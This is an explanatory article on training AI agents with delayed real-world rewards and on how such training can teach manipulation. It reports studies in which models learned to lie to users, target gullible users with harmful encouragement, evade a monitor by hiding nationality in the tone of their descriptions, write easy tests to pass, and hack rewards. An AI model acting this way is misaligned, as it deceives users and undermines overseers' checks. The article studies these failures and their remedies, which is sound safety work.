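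After eight days, Han and colleagues tested every daily version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The models may have improved partly for reasons other than better forecasting. They could visit prediction markets, where the odds already combine many people's judgements, so they may have partly learned to look up the crowd's odds. An answer without a valid probability earned −1, the worst possible reward, so they may also have improved partly by learning to follow the required format.

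Other studies have also found gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a larger model's Brier score by 27%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report 30–40% better calibration from training on more than 2,100 resolved market questions, and their model learned to search less. But *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that standard methods for this kind of training could lead to extreme overconfidence, gibberish or a complete collapse of training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early, before forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%.

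### What delay does to training

Feedback is typically quick when reinforcement learning is used in real products. Cursor's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, Han and colleagues waited a day, and Meta already had its click data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds few reinforcement learning systems in actual use, and those are mostly in settings with frequent decisions and frequent feedback. Many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

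Suppose the billing company instead rewards its agent when a customer hasn't left after 90 days. Each conversation involves 20 actions, but the only choice that matters is whether the agent corrects the wrong tariff or just refunds the money.

| Agent's choice | Conversations | Customer stays (reward 1) | Customer leaves (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and correct tariff | 5,000 | 4,800 (96%) | 200 |
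| Refund only | 5,000 | 4,750 (95%) | 250 |

The agent is rewarded 4,800 times for the right choice and 4,750 times for the wrong one. This difference is so small that the wrong choice would do better by chance in almost a third of batches of 100 conversations, split evenly between the two choices. Working out which actions led to the reward is called the credit assignment problem. The simplest approach gives all 20 actions in a conversation the same reward, including the 19 that made no difference.

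Long tasks have the same problem even without a long wait. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and Cursor notes that a single call to a nonexistent tool will hardly affect the final reward. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents work alone for longer, but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

Delay also makes the data out of date. With a new version every five hours, the company would release 432 versions during the 90 days. The basic method assumes that the actions in the data come from the model being trained, but they come from a much older version. The current model may no longer make that version's mistakes and may make new ones that aren't in the data.

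The company can correct for this by giving more weight to old conversations that the current model would be more likely to produce than the model that produced them. To do so, it has to record the probability of every action, which production systems do, according to the survey. But a conversation's weight is the product of the weights for its individual actions. If the current model is 20% more likely to take each of 20 actions, the weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and if it is 20% less likely, the weight is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. A few old conversations then dominate training, which makes the results even noisier.

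Alternatively, the company could keep the same version until its outcomes arrive, but then it could update the model only about four times a year instead of 1,750. Silver and Sutton suggest that waiting for real-world results may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

Some outcomes are never observed, and the missing ones are rarely a random sample. In FutureWorld, an average of 35.65% of questions had no available answer when the system checked, and Han and colleagues discarded those questions. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some sources were slow to publish.

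Suppose an agent forecasts whether 100 planned product launches will go ahead tomorrow. Seventy do, and the system can confirm 63 of them by the next evening. The other 30 are postponed, but the system can confirm only 9, because few news sites report that nothing happened. Among the 72 confirmed results, 88% of launches went ahead. Training on them would teach the agent to forecast 88% when the true rate is 70%. Cursor's discarded tool calls were a worse case of the same problem, because Composer's own actions could determine which of its results were discarded.

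### Faster rewards and what they cost

An intermediate reward is given before the final outcome. The billing company could reward the agent as soon as its records show the right refund and tariff. This reward comes within minutes and applies to the actions that matter, but the agent gets it for a correct record even if the customer's problem isn't solved. It also gives the agent a reason to exploit any error in the check.

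Training with several intermediate rewards takes constant maintenance. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, along with penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model also began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. Cursor had to watch for such behaviour and sometimes add further rewards to correct it.

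For Composer 2.5, Cursor also gave feedback at the point of a mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before that step and checked how the model's choice changed. It then trained the model to make the better choice without the reminder. This method works when the developer knows what the model should have done. It can't show whether an apology would have kept a customer, and it relies on the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

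A learned value estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right action. A second model learns from past conversations to predict the final outcome at each point, and each action's credit is the change in that prediction:

credit = predicted outcome after the action − predicted outcome before it.

Before the agent decides about the tariff, the customer's predicted chance of staying is 95.5%, the average of the predictions for the two choices. If the agent corrects the tariff, the prediction rises to 96% and the action scores +0.5 points. If it only refunds the money, the prediction falls to 95% and the action scores −0.5 points. Actions that don't change the prediction score zero. The agent gets this feedback immediately, and the score doesn't change if the customer later leaves because they are moving abroad.

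The method, called temporal-difference learning, is decades old, and Silver and Sutton credit it with early successes such as superhuman backgammon. They point out that training on human ratings made the method seem less necessary, because raters supplied the judgement that a value estimate would otherwise provide.

The value estimate has the same weakness as the surrogate index. The second model needs thousands of past conversations with known outcomes to learn a one-point difference, and its predictions may be wrong for behaviour it hasn't seen. Training the agent on these predictions makes this worse, because it rewards the agent for actions whose value the second model overestimates. The company would still have to check the predictions against some actual 90-day outcomes and retrain the second model when they differ.

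A single outcome can also provide feedback on several earlier decisions. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent to forecast each event at several earlier dates and rewards every forecast based on the result. This provides more training examples per event, but the rewards aren't independent. If an unlikely candidate wins an election, every sensible forecast made during the campaign receives a poor reward.

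## How training on outcomes can teach manipulation, and the remedies

A model that forecasts an election has almost no influence on who wins, but a support agent influences whether its customers complain, stay or leave. If its reward depends on those outcomes, the agent can get more reward by influencing the customers than by solving their problems.

1. The reward depends on what people later say or do, such as whether a customer stays for 90 days.
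2. People act partly on what they believe, and the agent's messages affect what they believe.
3. Some messages therefore raise the reward without helping anyone. The agent might falsely tell a customer that leaving would cost $200.
4. Training makes any action with an above-average reward more likely, however the agent earned that reward. The agent doesn't need to intend anything. It only has to write such a message occasionally by chance.

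In the earlier example, 96% of customers stayed when the agent corrected the tariff and 95% when it only refunded the money. If 98% stay after hearing about the invented fee, training favours the lie over both. The agent will also learn to lie sooner than it learns to correct the tariff, because lying gains more reward over a simple refund.

Manipulation is harder to catch when the reward comes later. An agent rewarded at the end of a conversation gains only from what the customer thinks at that moment, but one rewarded after 90 days can also gain from steps that work only in combination. For example, it might mention in March that complaints take months, then suggest in April that the customer wait for the next invoice. Each message looks harmless, and a reviewer would have to read both to notice that together they kept the customer from complaining.

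### Hidden incentives to change the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) analysed this problem for systems that recommend news. If developers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes.

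The incentive to change the users may exist without affecting what the system does. A recommender that learns only from the current click isn't rewarded for how it changes its future audience, so it doesn't act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They worry that developers can accidentally reveal it by changing the training method, even when the performance measure stays the same.

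They also point out that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. A good argument may change a reader's mind, and a system should not be trained to prevent that.

### Manipulation of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely in the next round.

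In one scenario, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them.

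Most real people wouldn't reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy scenario with only a minority of users being susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible, so other recognisable differences were enough.

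Spot checks can miss behaviour like this. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of them. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two obvious precautions worked badly. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy scenario, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

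The researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible. The study is good evidence that training will find and exploit a weakness in the people giving feedback, but it can't show how many real people have that weakness. It also doesn't support the claim about longer horizons. Rewards covering up to ten steps produced no clear increase in harm, although training was unstable at that length.

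El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages about the same subject, and the model learned from the winning one. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading content. The table gives their results for a method in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

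| Task | Qwen: win rate against its untrained version | Qwen: messages with false content | Llama: win rate against its untrained version | Llama: messages with false content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail it had invented.

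The figures in the abstract make the effect look larger than it is. The "188.6%" increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. Each task had 1,024 test items, so if each percentage is based on one message per item, Qwen's rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to about four messages. Only its rise in disinformation on social media is clearly too large to be chance. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose in both models, which is some evidence of a general tendency.

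In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales text 520 times (56%). Training on simulated shoppers therefore made the text somewhat more persuasive to real people, but this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

### What real users reward

Evidence from deployed assistants is less dramatic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

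They then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, the model had also learned to say goodbye and end conversations for no reason. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

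This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way the designers didn't intend, but it is hardly manipulation, because nobody was deceived and the researchers could spot the habit by reading the replies. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them and lost only 4% of its helpfulness score.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

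Users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which Claude had drafted a message that they sent to a partner or relative and then regretted. They did not give such low ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, because most of them still held those beliefs and so had no reason to complain.

The study shows that a developer who trained on these ratings would be rewarding some of the riskiest conversations. It is observational, so it doesn't show that training on ratings caused any of the conversations.

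### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated consequences, because real ones take time and may hurt someone.

The main test used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which of three products has it. After the conversation, the customer buys something or leaves, and a language model simulates what happens next. The customer rates the assistant only after this simulation. The simulation doesn't use the assistant's description of the product, so an exaggerated description can't make the outcome look better.

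Another language model played the customers during training, but Liang and colleagues tested the result on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

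The benefit is −1 if the product lacks the required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Customers were about equally happy with both assistants before they learned the outcome. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and immediate ratings alone wouldn't have revealed this.

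The difference is large, but the participants saw only ten shopping scenarios, and the outcomes were easy to simulate because they depended on simple facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences are harder to simulate when they unfold over many stages. The method also works only when the customer sees the consequence. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings couldn't reveal that an assistant had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

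### Rewarding steps for their foreseeable merit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach and keep consequences out of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every later reward in the task, so the agent learns to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

With MONA, the agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step,

rₜ + Aₜ,

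where Aₜ is a reviewer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The reviewer must make this judgement without seeing what the action led to. The billing agent's remark that complaints take months would then earn nothing from the complaint that never came. It would earn only what a reviewer thought of it at the time.

In one of their experiments, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

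With ordinary training, the model learned to get around the monitor by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then using the tone of the description to decide. The monitor rarely noticed. With MONA and the same rewards, the model did about as well as is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. Changing the nationality didn't affect its performance but sharply reduced the ordinary model's.

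In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

MONA is a strict form of process supervision, in which developers reward the steps of the work rather than only its result. Farquhar and colleagues credit step-level feedback to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Such feedback isn't enough on its own. The ordinary loan model also received a score for its first step, but training passed the reward for the final decision back to that step too.

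The scores for individual steps can't be based on results either. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by how well a fixed copy of the model could decide from it, the hidden signals returned. A learned value estimate, which makes delayed rewards easier to use, has the same weakness. If the invented $200 fee keeps customers from leaving, the estimate will rate mentioning the fee as a good move.

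MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, so a model can still flatter the reviewer. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that reviewers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

The third drawback is that someone has to supply good judgements. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined this in a toy world where an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In the original data, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA and perfect judgements. Heath replaced the perfect judgements with a learned model's predictions. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect judgements. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about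 a million in the original, which may explain the failure. The short training also makes the lack of cheating less reassuring, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have had time to learn to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest better monitoring first for today's systems and don't recommend MONA for them. Monitoring is how Cursor caught its model asking needless questions. The researchers expect MONA to become useful when agents can devise plans that no monitor would recognise as harmful.

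### Keeping outcomes for evaluation only

A company could also train its agent on reviewers' judgements and state checks, and use real outcomes only to evaluate it. The agent would then never receive a reward for influencing a customer. But if the company launches whichever version has the best outcomes, it still selects for anything that improves them.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating earns one point more in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round's reward learns to defect, as intended. The researchers then ran many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large groups, the learners often ended up cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate scored better because their earlier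 cooperation raised their later rewards, so the researchers' procedure copied them.

Cooperation is harmless here, but it stands for any action that leaves a learner worse off now and improves its future situation. In a toy simulation of a news service, the same kind of selection led to more accurate predictions, and users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers had built the effect of articles on interests into the simulation, so the size of the change is weak evidence about real services.

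Product teams select models in a similar way. OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update after comparing several candidates in tests with users. Han and colleagues at Meta propose blocking any release that lowers the predicted rate of heart reactions from users, while also checking helpfulness and accuracy.

Suppose the billing company builds eight versions of its agent, which differ in how well they solve problems and in how much false reassurance they give. These two traits are unrelated and raise retention equally. If the company launches the version with the best retention, that version will on average be one standard deviation better at solving problems than the others' average, and will give one standard deviation more false reassurance. If the company bases the next eight versions on the winner, the effect builds up.

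Selection still shapes an agent much less than training does. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information about what keeps customers, or 36 bits over twelve monthly launches, while training can use information from every conversation. Using outcomes only for evaluation therefore slows the problem greatly.

The company can slow it further with a guardrail on false statements. It can also track one outcome, such as a yearly survey of former customers, that it never uses to choose between versions. If retention keeps rising while this outcome gets worse, selection has probably gone wrong.

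Krueger and colleagues tried another solution. They rotated the learners among several copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the game but failed in the news service. It would also be awkward for the billing company, because if customers moved between versions, the company couldn't tell which version had solved a problem.

### Whether to trust approval or outcomes

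Defenders of outcome-based training can reply that approval is at least as easy to game. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, describes how ratings that reward affirmation teach a model to endorse whatever the user believes. The experiments support this reply. Williams and colleagues got their most disturbing results from ratings given after one or two exchanges, and the dishonest shopping assistant also learned from immediate ratings. A reward based on the true outcome would have discouraged both lies, because the traveller has no ticket and the television lacks 8K resolution.

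Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on consequences makes multi-step hacks possible again, as it did in the loan experiment. They would rather prevent these hacks with MONA and deal with flattery separately, for example by giving reviewers better tools.

These experiments disagree largely because they counted different things as good outcomes. The shopping test measured whether customers got what they wanted, so more information about that outcome made the assistant more honest. In the loan test, the measured outcome rewarded discrimination, so the model discriminated as soon as it had a way to. Measuring consequences corrects a flattering judgement only if the measure is sound and the agent can't influence it by other means. For example, a bank balance is hard to dispute, but agents in simulated businesses increased theirs by lying to suppliers.

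The case against long horizons has less evidence than the case against approval. That evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy grid, and the one attempt to train on longer conversations found no additional harm. But that finding isn't very reassuring, because the concern is mainly about agents that plan better than those small models.

For the billing agent, the choice could look like this.

| Possible reward | How the agent could raise it without helping | Sensible use |
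|---|---|---|
| The records show the right refund and tariff | By exploiting a fault in the check | Training, after testing the grader |
| The next invoice is correct | With difficulty, if a separate system produces it | Training |
| The customer's rating | By flattery or false promises | Training, if the customer has seen the next invoice |
| No further contact for 30 days | By discouraging complaints | Evaluation, with a guardrail on access to staff |
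| The customer stays for 90 days | By making false claims about leaving | Evaluation, with a check for false statements |

These answers depend on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can edit the list of tariffs, for instance, it could make a wrong invoice count as correct by changing the price the invoice is checked against.
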